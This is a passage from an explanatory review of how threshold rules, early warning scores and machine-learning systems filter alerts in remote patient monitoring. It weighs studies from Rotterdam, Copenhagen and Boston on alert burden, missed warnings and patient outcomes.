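# AI triage of alerts in remote patient monitoring: what the evidence shows about alert noise and clinician control

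## How home monitoring produces alerts and how a filter is judged

Remote patient monitoring is the collection of health readings from patients outside the clinic for clinicians to review. The readings may come from a blood pressure cuff used twice a day, a sensor worn on the arm around the clock, or a pacemaker. Hospitals use it to follow people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and heart failure, and to treat at home some patients who would otherwise occupy a hospital bed. No clinic has the staff to look at every reading, so software compares each one with a preset limit. When a reading crosses the limit, the software sends an alert, which is a message asking a clinician to look at the reading or the patient. Most alerts need no action, and developers have tried to reduce their number or sort them by urgency, which clinicians call triage. They have used simple rules,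 scores, machine learning and, lately, language models.

### From the cuff to the phone call

A blood pressure programme at the Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam gives a detailed picture of the route an alert takes. There van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, counted a year's alerts and what became of them. (One of the five authors works for Luscii, the company behind the monitoring platform.)

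During a measurement week, the patient takes two readings in the morning and two in the evening. The cuff sends each reading by Bluetooth to an app, which forwards it to a hospital dashboard, where software checks it against preset limits. A single systolic reading (the upper number) of 170 mmHg or more, or a single diastolic reading (the lower number) of 105 mmHg or more, triggers a threshold alert. The platform also sends alerts when a series of readings is off target or the patient has forgotten to measure. It closes many alerts itself, sometimes with an automatic message to the patient. The rest join a queue for specialised nurses, who work office hours, so an alert from Saturday waits until Monday. The nurse looks at the readings and may ask the patient about missed tablets or consult a doctor. The nurse then either closes the alert with an administrative note or contacts the patient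 by phone or secure message, sometimes to change the treatment.

Over the year, 174 patients sent 30,184 readings, and there were 17,293 alerts. The platform closed 13,647 of these, mostly alerts about missed measurements. Nurses handled the remaining 3,646, grouping each patient's alerts by day into 2,101 cases. Of these cases, 1,626 (77%) ended in an administrative note and 475 in a call or message. Only 150 of the 2,101 cases, or one in fourteen, led to a change in treatment.

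Other programmes divide the work differently. *Development and implementation of a nurse-based remote patient monitoring program* (Coffey, Christopherson and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, where clinical assistants check odd values and ring patients who have not taken their readings. Software colours the readings and sorts them by severity. Nurses follow written decision trees and refer problems that need a doctor to the patient's own doctor. The care team can set limits for a whole programme or for one patient. Nurses are on duty 16 hours a day, every day. *Insights from a single centre implementation* describes a British programme for patients with an irregular heartbeat, where staff look at the dashboard twice a day. Between 8pm and 8am, patients with warning signs have to ring the national helplines. Even with good software, staff at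 the monitoring hub may not see a worrying 10pm reading until morning.

### Why fixed limits produce noise

Some alerts are triggered by false readings, which can occur when a cuff is loose or the arm moves under a sensor. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) point out that these errors, called artefacts, are more likely at home than on a ward because patients at home move more and vary in how consistently they wear the devices.

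Accurate readings can also cause unnecessary alerts, because a wearable sensor records patients while they climb stairs, talk and sleep, whereas a nurse on a ward usually measures them awake, upright and still. In *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022), all employees of the company that makes the sensor, applied several sets of alert rules to stored readings from 76 patients in hospital-at-home programmes. They counted the four-hour periods in which at least one alert would have gone out. The patients' median breathing rate was 19.3 breaths a minute, so a limit of 20 was within their ordinary range and produced more than twice as many periods with an alert as a limit of 25. Setting the oxygen limit at 92% instead of 91% added about a third. How often the software checks the readings matters even more than the limit. One set of rules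 produced 235 periods with an alert when applied to a reading every 12 hours, and 1,899 when applied to a reading every 15 minutes.

Some patients also have normal readings that lie near or beyond the limit. One person in that dataset had a median oxygen saturation of 92.6%, with normal pulse and breathing. From the same readings, a limit of 92% applied to an hourly median would have produced 3.1 alerts a day, and a limit of 91% would have produced 2.3. A rule that required both fast breathing and an oxygen level below 90% would have produced one alert every five days.

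A single event can also send many alerts. In one set-up Sigvardt and colleagues tested, the system repeated an alert every ten minutes while the deviation lasted, so an hour of low oxygen counted as about six alerts. This is one reason to be careful with totals, because a filter that only merges repeats will show a large reduction without separating important alerts from unimportant ones.

Because these causes affect particular patients, the noise is very unevenly spread. In Rotterdam, 25 patients accounted for 45% of the nurses' work. Staff reviewed those 25 and made changes for 13. Three could have looser limits, three needed a lesson in taking measurements, and seven left the programme for ordinary care because they could not manage the technology or the schedule. None of these remedies requires AI, so a fair test of an AI filter would compare it with a programme that had already applied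 them.

### What the noise does to clinicians

The usual argument for filtering is that it reduces alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly to alerts, or miss them, after repeated exposure to ones that need no action. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications on the problem and describe a "crying wolf" effect, in which false alerts make staff trust alerts less and less until they disregard a real one. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* recalled a colleague who missed a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alert.

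The evidence for this argument is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Most of the studies that Michels and colleagues found rely on questionnaires and come from hospitals, mainly from intensive care. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, where AF stands for alarm fatigue, nurses who estimated that fewer than 30% of alerts were useless had a mean fatigue score of 27.6, compared with 35.4 among those who estimated more than 70%. The nurses were surveyed only once, and fatigue may well lead a nurse to judge more alerts useless. Bedside monitors also interrupt other work with noise, while most home readings end up in a list on a screen. A long list could plausibly dull attention in the same way, but these studies did not measure that.

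### Hiding, labelling and ranking

A system can suppress an alert, label it, or change its place in the queue. A suppressed alert is hidden, so clinicians see it only if someone looks for it. A labelled alert stays in view with a marker such as a colour or an urgency rating. The app in *A Nudge Theory–Based Mobile Health Intervention for Self-Management* labels a blood pressure of 140/90 or above red and the band just below it orange, and staff then check for measurement error. The Mayo Clinic's software both labels alerts and ranks them.

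Hiding, labelling and ranking alerts differ in what happens when the system makes a mistake. If it wrongly hides an alert, the nurse doesn't see it and can't correct the error. If it applies the wrong label, the nurse can still see the reading but may accept the label without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. A wrong rank delays review, and if the shift ends before staff reach the bottom of the list, the remaining alerts are in effect hidden. Labels can also hide alerts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts transmissions from implanted heart devices into "safe", "caution" and "critical". Clinicians review only the last two, so they don't see transmissions labelled "safe".

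Many systems that label or rank build on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a British hospital score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current version. Staff give up to three points for each of six signs (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature) and add two if the patient needs extra oxygen. They call for urgent review at a total of 5 and an emergency team at 7. On the chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a breathing rate of 22, an oxygen saturation of 94% and a pulse of 112 add up to 5, although each is only mildly abnormal. Staff use a separate oxygen scale for patients whose target saturation is 88–92%, and a clinician's concern overrides the score.

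### Measuring a filter's accuracy

An invented example helps with the terms. Suppose 1,000 readings arrive, of which 20 need action and 980 do not.

A simple threshold flags 19 of the 20 cases that need action and misses 1. Its sensitivity, the share of cases needing action that it flags, is 95%. It also flags 392 of the 980 cases that need no action and leaves the other 588 unflagged. Its specificity, the share of cases needing no action that it leaves unflagged, is 60%. The nurses receive 19 + 392 = 411 alerts, of which 19 need action. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that need action, is therefore 4.6%.

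If a filter with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity replaced the threshold, it would catch 18 cases, miss 2, and flag 98 readings that need no action. The nurses would receive 116 alerts, with a positive predictive value of 15.5%. That value depends on the patients as well as the software. If only 10 of the 1,000 readings needed action, the same filter would send 108 alerts, 9 of them true, for a positive predictive value of 8.3%.

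The filter spares the nurses 294 needless alerts but misses one more patient. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether it is better, because that depends on what a miss does to the patient. Leaving aside the work on the true alerts, the filter is worth having if the harm of the extra miss is smaller than the burden of reviewing 294 needless alerts. At five minutes each, the time that van Steenkiste and colleagues assumed for an administrative note, those alerts would take 24.5 hours. Most clinics would gladly save those hours if the missed case were a moderately raised blood pressure that would show up again the next day, but not if it were a patient with pneumonia whose oxygen was falling.

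Alert fatigue could erase the threshold's advantage of one patient, which assumes that nurses respond to all 19 true alerts in a list of 411. If they missed two of these but no true alerts in the filter's shorter list, more patients would get a response with the filter, despite its lower sensitivity. The main argument for filtering therefore depends on how list length affects nurses' responses, which the software's accuracy figures don't measure.

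The example also assumes that somebody knows which 20 readings need action. In a study, that knowledge comes from a reference standard, the judgement or outcome against which researchers score the system. A good reference standard for home readings is hard to find. Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, reviewed the records for 552 alerts sent to a family practice in Philadelphia. The alerts went out only if three of the last ten readings were above target or one was very high, a rule that had already removed cruder noise. Clinicians acted on 62.1% of the alerts, but these actions ranged from changing a medicine to attempting a phone call. They changed a medicine in response to only 17.4%.

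Inaction also does not prove that an alert was useless. Clinicians left care unchanged after 209 alerts and recorded no reason for 196 of them. Two physicians who reviewed the records could infer a reason for 106 of those: the readings were close to target or falling, or the patient had just started a new drug. They could not infer a reason for the other 90, and Lee and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had opened those messages. A filter trained to imitate these clinicians would learn to hide alerts they had neglected as well as those they had sensibly set aside.

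### Three questions for every study

Evaluators can judge an alert filter by how many alerts it removed, what it missed, and whether patients did better. Each criterion requires different evidence, and most studies provide only some of it.

The number of alerts removed is the easiest measure to obtain. It is usually assessed through the alert burden, the number of alerts reaching clinicians per patient over a stated time. Researchers can count this in live use, or run a new rule over stored readings and project what would have happened. In Rotterdam, van Steenkiste and colleagues projected that raising the systolic limit from 170 to 180 mmHg would remove 471 of 873 alerts, or 54%, and they considered the change relatively safe. Nurses had taken clinical action on 253 of the 873. The study applies average percentages rather than tracing how many of those 253 were among the 471, so it does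 not establish how many alerts needing action the higher limit would miss.

The number of alerts a filter removes is not enough to judge it, because the count is the same whether those alerts were noise or emergencies, and a filter that hid every alert would score 100%. Finding missed emergencies requires examining the suppressed alerts, or following all the patients and looking for those who deteriorated without an alert. Zahradka and colleagues had no record of how their patients fared, and say they could therefore describe only the volume of alerts. Sigvardt and colleagues did follow their patients, but with 98 people and few serious events they could not tell whether their filter preserved the warnings that mattered. Even a complete review of suppressed alerts overlooks patients who sent no readings. One of Zahradka's patients had a median oxygen saturation of 79%, probably because the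 sensor was poorly positioned, but wore the device only a fifth of the time and so would have triggered no alerts under several of the rules.

Whether patients did better is a separate question, because a correct alert helps only if someone responds in time with a treatment that works. In Philadelphia, when clinicians acted, they took 3.2 days on average. A miss may also do no harm if the patient feels ill and rings the clinic. Studies therefore have to measure health outcomes directly and compare them with those of a similar group. Coffey and colleagues report that 0.5% of Covid-19 patients who used the Mayo Clinic's equipment died, against 1.7% of those who enrolled and did not use it. People too ill or too isolated to use a tablet may have been at greater risk to begin with, so the difference does not show that monitoring prevented deaths. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Influential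 Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients* summarises several in heart failure that found no significant reduction in deaths.

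## Copenhagen: filtering alerts by the size and duration of a deviation

Many home readings that trigger an alert are only slightly abnormal, or abnormal only for a moment. A filter can therefore wait before sending an alert, and wait longer when the deviation is small. Sigvardt and colleagues applied such a filter to recordings from 98 patients whom Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen had sent home after an acute illness. Their filter uses fixed rules and no machine learning, so its results are a baseline that a learning system ought to beat.

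A chest patch measured the patients' pulse and breathing rate, a wrist sensor measured their oxygen levels, and a cuff took their blood pressure once an hour. The patients were monitored for 8,372 hours in total, a median of 71 hours each. Their median age was 66, and about half had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that often lowers oxygen levels. All had met the ordinary criteria for discharge, so they were probably more stable than people who receive hospital treatment at home.

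### Fourteen rules

The researchers processed the same recordings in three ways. With no filtering, the software generated an alert whenever a reading stayed beyond its limit for more than a minute. With artefact removal, it first discarded false readings, then generated alerts and repeated them every ten minutes while the deviation lasted. The full filter also removed artefacts, but it required a deviation to last a set time before generating an alert, with shorter times for more extreme readings. If the deviation continued, the alert repeated after ten minutes.

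The table shows eight of the fourteen rules, with the mean number of alerts per patient per day under each method. The other six rules, for slow pulse and high or low blood pressure, together produced about two alerts a day before filtering.

| Reading | Time required by the full filter | No filtering | Artefact removal | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen 92% or lower | 60 minutes | 24 | 19 | 1.0 |
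| Oxygen 88% or lower | 10 minutes | 7.8 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Oxygen 85% or lower | 5 minutes | 4.2 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Oxygen 80% or lower | 1 minute | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Breathing rate 24 or more | 5 minutes | 17 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Breathing rate 5 or less | 1 minute | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pulse 111 or more | 60 minutes | 9.1 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Pulse above 130 | 30 minutes | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

Suppose a patient's oxygen falls to 90% for 45 minutes. The full filter sends no alert, because the 92% rule requires an hour and the reading never reaches 88%. If the oxygen falls to 87% for 12 minutes, the filter sends an alert after 10 minutes. The patient recovers before a repeat is due at 20 minutes, so the nurse receives one alert. If the oxygen stays at 90% for an hour and a half, the filter sends the first alert after 60 minutes and repeats it every ten minutes.

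To limit errors from movement, the researchers kept only the highest oxygen value in each five-minute window. If the software applied its rules to those values, it could have missed a two-minute fall to 78%, even though the shortest rule, for 80%, requires only one minute.

None of the fourteen rules learns from data, but the study's registration, *Alert Burden When Monitoring Patients at Home (WARD-HOME I)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, calls the filtering "AI-driven". *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) classes fixed limits as "simple AI" and reserves "advanced AI" for systems that learn from past data. A hospital that buys "AI" alert filtering may therefore be buying a list of rules like this one.

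### From 74 alerts a day to 5

Without filtering, the median was 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing artefacts reduced it to 67, and the full filter reduced it to 5. Most of the reduction came from alerts for mildly low oxygen, fast breathing and a pulse of 111 or more. The number of alerts for oxygen saturation of 80% or lower and for very slow breathing hardly changed.

One of the larger cuts was in alerts for a pulse above 130, which almost disappeared because the full filter ignores such a pulse until it has lasted half an hour. These alerts are harder to dismiss as noise, because 37 of the 98 patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can come with a very fast pulse. Clinicians need to decide whether a nurse should be alerted to 20 minutes at 140 beats a minute, and they can't make that decision from the alert count.

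The median number of alerts fell from 74 to 5, a reduction of 93%, but Sigvardt and colleagues report 84%. Their figure is probably based on means, which give more weight than medians do to patients with many alerts. For example, if three hypothetical patients' daily alerts fell from 40, 74 and 200 to 1, 5 and 40, the median would fall by 93% and the mean by 85%. The mean counts reported for all fourteen rules add up to roughly 69 alerts a day without filtering and 9 with the full filter. That is a fall of 87%, at the upper end of the paper's confidence interval of 81% to 87%.

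The mean is more useful than the median for planning staffing, because a clinic has to deal with the alerts from all its patients. At the mean of nine alerts each, 20 patients would generate 180 a day, whereas an estimate based on the median of five would be 100. Alerts peaked at around 7pm, when a service that keeps office hours, like the one in Rotterdam, is closed.

Different rules for repeating alerts could also have inflated the reduction. The paper gives a ten-minute interval between repeats for artefact removal and for the full filter, but no repeat rule for the unfiltered data, so comparing the unfiltered data with the full filter may mix two changes. A change in repeats might even explain why alerts for oxygen of 88% or lower rose after artefact removal, which the researchers tentatively attribute to better signal quality. But the summed means still fell by about 85% between artefact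 removal and the full filter, which use the same interval, so the rules on severity and duration account for nearly all of the reduction.

Those rules remove repeat alerts as well as whole episodes. If a patient's oxygen saturation stayed at 91% for 65 minutes, the full filter would send one alert instead of about seven, and the nurse would learn of the episode either way. Sigvardt and colleagues counted alerts rather than episodes, so the share of episodes that the filter removed entirely is unknown. The baseline also depends partly on the interval chosen between repeat alerts. Eske Aasvang and Christian Meyhoff, who co-wrote the study, say in an article for ESAIC, a European society of anaesthetists, that standard monitors typically repeat an alert every two minutes. With that interval, the starting count and the percentage reduction would both have been larger.

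The same research group had already tried this approach in hospital. Kjærgaard, Aasvang and colleagues applied artefact removal and then duration rules to recordings from 716 patients on general wards. The median fell from 137 alerts per patient per day to 101 after artefact removal, and to 19 after the duration rules. They report an overall reduction of 86%, which matches the fall in the median, so the comparable figure for the home study is 93% rather than 84%.

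Sigvardt and colleagues suggest that the home patients had fewer alerts because they were less ill and closer to their usual state. The counting method may also have contributed. In the ward study's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using Technical Filtering and Clinical Criteria to Reduce Vital Sign Alarms*, the researchers set the unfiltered alert to go off after 15 seconds beyond the limit, whereas the home study required more than a minute. They also pointed out that their recordings included no response from staff. On a working ward, a nurse who gave oxygen after the first alert might have prevented later ones.

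### Three patients with serious events

Fourteen of the home patients had a serious adverse event within 30 days, a category that included death, intensive care and readmission. Only three of them had the event during monitoring or within 24 hours afterwards. Two of these three events were respiratory, and the paper does not specify the third. In the 24 hours before the event, the three patients had 17, 22 and 34 alerts without filtering, and 0, 3 and 8 with the full filter.

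The patient with no remaining alerts shows that the filter can remove every alert in the day before a serious event. This doesn't prove that a warning was missed, because the study did not establish whether any of the 17 original alerts were related to the illness. The other two cases don't count as successes either, since their 3 and 8 alerts might have come too early to mean anything or concerned an unrelated reading. One in three is almost useless as an estimate of how often the filter misses such patients, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

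Without filtering, all three patients had fewer than 36 alerts, which put them in the lowest quarter of the group, where the median was 74. With the full filter, the middle half of the group had between 1 and 13 alerts a day, and none of the three had more than 13. These patients therefore did not stand out for having many alerts, before or after filtering. They may have worn their sensors for only part of the day, and three people are too few to settle the matter, but the figures do not suggest that the alerts left after filtering were more meaningful.

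The remaining volume is also large relative to the number of serious events. At about nine alerts a day over 349 patient-days, the full filter would have sent about 3,000 alerts. Eleven of them fell in the day before one of the three events. Many of the others may have deserved a response, since a patient can need treatment without having a serious adverse event. But the study reports no clinical judgement of them, so a positive predictive value cannot be calculated from its data.

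Sigvardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that the study permits no conclusions about diagnostic performance. They originally intended to assess whether the filters maintained "clinical relevance", according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, and their preprint's abstract still listed the ability to detect complications as an aim. In the published paper, they limit the aim to the number of alerts, which is all that the data can support.

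Aasvang and Meyhoff go further in their article for ESAIC, writing that AI reduces alerts several-fold "without loss of sensitivity". One of the two papers they cite for this is the ward study by Kjærgaard and colleagues. That study set out to describe the reduction in alerts, and its main results are alert counts, which cannot establish sensitivity. Aasvang and Meyhoff also declare a commercial interest, as they founded WARD247, the company set up to sell the monitoring system that uses these filters.

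The rules rest on a hypothesis that longer deviations do more harm, and the evidence for it is mixed. Aagaard and colleagues describe two studies of hospital patients on the same monitoring system. Neither found a significant association between the frequency or total duration of abnormal readings and later serious events, except for slow breathing in medical patients. Results for particular complications were more favourable. Patients who later had heart muscle damage had spent about 14 minutes longer with oxygen below 85%, though with wide uncertainty. Ward staff treat patients whose readings look bad, which could hide a real link between duration and harm. Still, the hypothesis needs testing in patients at home before a clinic relies on it to withhold alerts for an hour.

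### Longer delays and personal limits

Delays remove so many alerts because most deviations are short. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* reports a simulation on recordings from 3,430 ward patients, in which 71% of alerts for fast breathing would have lasted 30 seconds or less. With an oxygen saturation limit of 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the expected alerts from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day.

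The Copenhagen rules vary the delay with the severity of the deviation. Sigvardt and colleagues cite a precedent from the operating theatre called an adaptive delay. When the patient's pulse crosses the first limit the anaesthetist has set, the software waits 60 seconds before it sends an alert. It waits 15 seconds at a second, more extreme limit and 6 seconds at a third. On recordings of 25 heart operations, this method removed 73.5% of the alerts that anaesthetists considered irrelevant and missed 13 of the 645 events (2%) that they considered relevant. In each of the 13, the reading returned within its limit seconds before the delay ran out, perhaps because the anaesthetist on duty had already treated the patient. Patients at home have nobody standing by, and the Copenhagen delays last up to an hour, so the 2% cannot be used to estimate what those rules would miss.

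A longer delay reduced early warnings in a simulation based on data from a surgical ward in Amsterdam. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* (van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2021) analysed 39 patients who wore a chest patch after surgery and had 18 adverse events between them. The ward's existing system waited for seven abnormal readings in a row, or about 14 minutes, and sent 0.49 alerts per patient per day. For seven of the 18 events, it sent a relevant alert before staff confirmed the diagnosis. With a simulated wait of 12 readings, or about 24 minutes, alerts fell by about half to 0.25 per patient per day, and the number of events with an early warning fell from seven to six. If alerts during treatment also count, the number of events with a relevant alert fell from 11 to 9. These numbers are small, but the Copenhagen study could not measure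 how many warnings a longer delay would lose.

A person with COPD whose doctors aim for an oxygen level of 88–92% could trigger even the hour-long 92% rule while well, which makes limits based on the patient's own readings attractive. Van Rossum and colleagues tested that idea by setting limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of each patient's readings from the first 24 hours. The number of events with an early warning rose from seven to ten, but alerts rose almost fourfold, to 1.81 a day, and 83% of them were false, compared with 59% under the original system. Part of that increase comes from the method itself, because about one in fifty readings from a stable patient will fall outside such limits.

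Patient-specific limits improved sensitivity in this work but increased false alerts, although Sigvardt and colleagues cite it as evidence that such limits can reduce false alerts while maintaining sensitivity. Of the six changes that van Rossum and colleagues tested separately, only one reduced alerts without losing a warning. Lowering the minimum limits for pulse and breathing rate at night, when sleeping patients breathe more slowly, reduced alerts from 0.49 to 0.45 a day.

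## Hospital care at home: thresholds, a score and machine learning compared

The Copenhagen study counted alerts but did not establish which ones mattered. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (*Applied Clinical Informatics*, 2026) does assess this. It compared threshold alerts, NEWS and a machine-learning system using stored recordings from the same 526 acutely ill patients, with a median age of 71, who had received hospital care at home. The researchers used health records to identify where clinicians had changed a patient's management and where something had gone wrong. Biofourmis, a company that sells monitoring software, funded the work.

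MedPath's *Prediction of Patient Deterioration Using Machine Learning* reproduces a trial registration from Brigham and Women's Hospital, part of the same group. The registration very probably describes this study, because it has the same three-way comparison and main measure, and another copy of it, Syfrah (2021), lists 526 participants. The patients had conditions such as infections, heart failure and COPD, and stayed in the programme for five days on average. In the registration, the machine-learning system is the Biovitals Index, Biofourmis's own product.

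### How each system decides to send an alert

For the threshold alerts, clinical teams set limits for pulse and breathing rate, and falls also triggered an alert. This produced 0.132 alerts per patient-hour, or about three per patient per day. The unfiltered Copenhagen recordings produced far more, roughly 69 a day, partly because many of those alerts were for oxygen, which the Boston thresholds did not cover. The machine-learning system was therefore compared with a baseline that already had fairly few alerts.

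The number of alerts from NEWS, which adds up points for several vital signs, depends heavily on how often staff or software calculate the score and which scores trigger an alert. Zahradka and colleagues applied part of NEWS2 to readings taken every four hours, with an alert at a combined score of 5 or a score of 3 on any single sign, and got about one alert per patient per day. In the Boston study, NEWS produced 0.005 alerts per patient-hour, or about one per patient every eight days. The patients differed, but the eightfold gap suggests that "a NEWS alert" meant different things in the two studies.

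The machine-learning system uses anomaly detection, which means it looks for unusual patterns in pulse, breathing rate and activity rather than readings beyond a fixed limit. It is unsupervised, meaning it learns without examples labelled "deteriorating" or "stable".

Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence* reproduces the description of the Biovitals software that Biofourmis gave to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2019. The Boston researchers may have used a different version. The software builds a baseline for each patient from 3 to 13 hours of data collected during the first 24 hours, and updates it as new readings arrive. For each half-hour, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how far the relationships among the patient's vital signs have moved from that baseline while the patient is fairly inactive. A score up to 0.3 means little or no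 change, and a score above 0.7 means a significant change.

Suppose a patient normally has a resting pulse of 68 and takes 15 breaths a minute. Later, while lying still, the patient has a pulse of 92 and takes 22 breaths a minute. Limits of 100 for pulse and 25 for breathing rate would produce no alert, but an anomaly detector could, because both readings are unusual for this person. Another patient, whose resting pulse is always 104, would repeatedly exceed the pulse limit, but the detector would not flag that pulse as unusual.

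When treatment starts on a day the patient is ill, software that uses a personal baseline may learn the illness as normal. A patient who stays dangerously unwell may then produce no alert, while one who recovers moves away from the baseline. The software also has few earlier readings to compare with on the first day, which is a fifth of an average stay. In the test of Sentinel, a language-model agent described in a later section, an adaptive baseline missed most of the readings that needed action.

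### Fewer alerts, and fewer useful ones

Both alternatives sent significantly fewer alerts than the thresholds, and a larger share of their alerts were useful. The researchers counted an alert as useful if it corresponded to a change in clinical management. The table applies their rates to an imaginary service with 100 patients, or 2,400 patient-hours a day.

| System | Alerts per patient-hour | Positive predictive value | Alerts a day for 100 patients | Useful alerts | Other alerts |
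|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.132 | 7.3% | 317 | 23 | 294 |
| NEWS | 0.005 | 24.7% | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Machine learning | 0.032 | 18.1% | 77 | 14 | 63 |

Replacing the thresholds with machine learning would remove 76% of all alerts but also 40% of the useful ones. Replacing them with NEWS would remove 96% of all alerts and 87% of the useful ones. The abstract concludes that both alternatives had "higher overall performance in recognizing clinically important events". This fits the fact that a larger share of their alerts were useful, but both produced fewer useful alerts than the thresholds did.

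Moving from thresholds to machine learning removes 231 alerts that led to no change but also loses 9 useful ones, a ratio of about 25 to 1. Moving from machine learning to NEWS removes another 54 alerts that led to no change and loses 11 more useful ones, a ratio of only 5 to 1. At five minutes per alert, as in the Rotterdam estimate, the first switch would save about 19 hours of staff time a day and the second about four and a half. A service overwhelmed by threshold alerts would have good reason to consider the first switch, but the second looks much harder to justify unless staff had another way to find the same problems.

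The 9 or 20 lost alerts may represent fewer missed patients than that, because here, as in Copenhagen, several alerts can concern one episode. Machine learning may have found as many problems as the thresholds with fewer repeats, or it may have missed some altogether. Settling this would require counting separate clinical events and how many of them each system detected.

The thresholds' low positive predictive value is similar to that of other programmes. One in fourteen threshold alerts corresponded to a change in management, and one in fourteen cases in Rotterdam led to a change in treatment, although the patients and the counting differed. Looser definitions that include other responses, such as phone calls, give higher figures. In *Impact of telemonitoring home care patients*, a randomised trial in people with heart failure or chronic lung disease, staff recorded 82.4% of alerts without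 taking further action. Most of the rest led to a phone call, which does not necessarily involve a change in management.

Simple rules can also greatly reduce alerts without machine learning. Zahradka and colleagues compared rules based on single vital signs with a set in which three of the four rules required two signs to be abnormal together. The combined set, which also had some looser limits, reduced the number of four-hour periods with an alert by 70% to 91%, depending on the settings. They could not check what it missed. A useful next study would compare the anomaly detector with both simple combined rules and the clinical teams' existing limits.

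### Predicting a safety event

The Boston researchers also tested whether the alerts identified patients who had a safety event. They used a composite outcome, which combines several kinds of event. The MedPath registration lists these as an overnight visit, an extra unplanned visit, a transfer back to hospital, death, delirium, loss of consciousness, or another major event.

The comparison used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, usually called the area under the curve. This is the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen case with a safety event as more worrying than a randomly chosen case without one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The thresholds scored 0.557, NEWS 0.578 and machine learning 0.656.

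Machine learning did best on this measure, but its result of 0.656 is weak for a system that determines which patients a nurse hears about. The thresholds and NEWS were only slightly better than chance. The researchers conclude that "all alarms require improvement".

The area under the curve also doesn't show how many events the system would miss, which is the figure a clinic most needs. For an alert that is simply on or off, the area equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. An area of about 0.656 could come from a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 51%, or from 40% and 91%. With the first pair of values, the system would miss 20 of every 100 events and flag almost half of the uneventful cases, while with the second it would miss 60 events and flag 9% of the uneventful cases. The abstract does not report the balance between sensitivity and specificity for the Boston systems.

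An earlier study of the Biovitals Index produced a much better figure. *Observational study on wearable biosensors and machine learning-based remote monitoring* (Un, Wong and colleagues, 2021) followed 34 patients with mild Covid-19 in a Hong Kong hospital and reported an area of 0.93, against 0.64 for NEWS2. The index sent an alert before 16 of 17 episodes of worsening, with only two false alerts. But the patients' median age was 32, and that version of the software also used symptoms and other medical data. The study also counted a new rise in NEWS2 as worsening. A patient's score would usually have been low just before such a rise, which may have put NEWS2 at a disadvantage as a predictor. The Boston figure comes from a far larger group of older, sicker patients, so it is the better guide to hospital care at home.

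### Labels taken from health records

The researchers compared the three systems retrospectively, so they could test each one on the same patients, but some of the alerts may have influenced the care in the records. If nurses saw only the threshold alerts at the time, acting on one could have made it count as "useful". This could not happen with a machine-learning alert that nobody saw. The safety composite has the same problem, since a threshold alert at 2am could have prompted the unplanned visit that counted as an event. Both effects would favour the thresholds, so the machine-learning system might do better in live use than it did here.

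Coincidence could inflate the figures for every system. Clinicians often change treatment during an acute illness, so an alert on the morning of a planned change might look useful although it contributed nothing. How often this happens depends on how close in time an alert and a change must be to count as a match, and on whether the person labelling the records knew which system had sent the alert.

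The systems also differed in what they measured. NEWS includes oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and consciousness, which neither the thresholds nor the anomaly detector used, while only the thresholds included a fall alert. The results therefore reflect differences in both sensors and software, and can't isolate the effect of machine learning. *Wearable sensor derived decompensation index for continuous remote monitoring* shows how much the choice of measurements can matter. In the two days before 22 Covid-19 patients went into hospital, an index calculated from a wearable sensor triggered alerts for 19 of them, compared with 10 for simulated limits on oxygen and temperature. Four of the 22 had taken no oxygen readings in those two days, so no oxygen limit could have triggered an alert for them then.

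### Biofourmis's part in the study

Biofourmis had ties to the Boston programme beyond funding. Biofourmis (2020) announced that it had developed its hospital-at-home platform with Brigham and Women's Hospital. According to the hospital, David Levine, the principal investigator named in the registration, had reported grants from the company in connection with earlier work. These ties are a reason to repeat the study independently, especially because researchers make many choices when they label records. Not all the published results favoured the sponsor, however. NEWS, which is free to use, had the highest positive predictive value, and the company's type of system reached an area under the curve of only 0.656.

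The FDA cleared the Biovitals software in August 2019 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2019). In the text that Innolitics reproduces, Biofourmis describes a patient monitor without alarms, with past data that a practitioner reviews once a day. It adds that the index is not intended for decisions about treatment. The tests behind the clearance compared the index with three physicians' judgements of changes in the vital signs of 50 emergency patients. They did not check whether the index predicted harm. Yet Biofourmis announced that the index "alerts providers" to changes. A hospital that wanted to use it for immediate alerts would need evidence, and possibly a clearance, for that use.

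### AMC Health's projection

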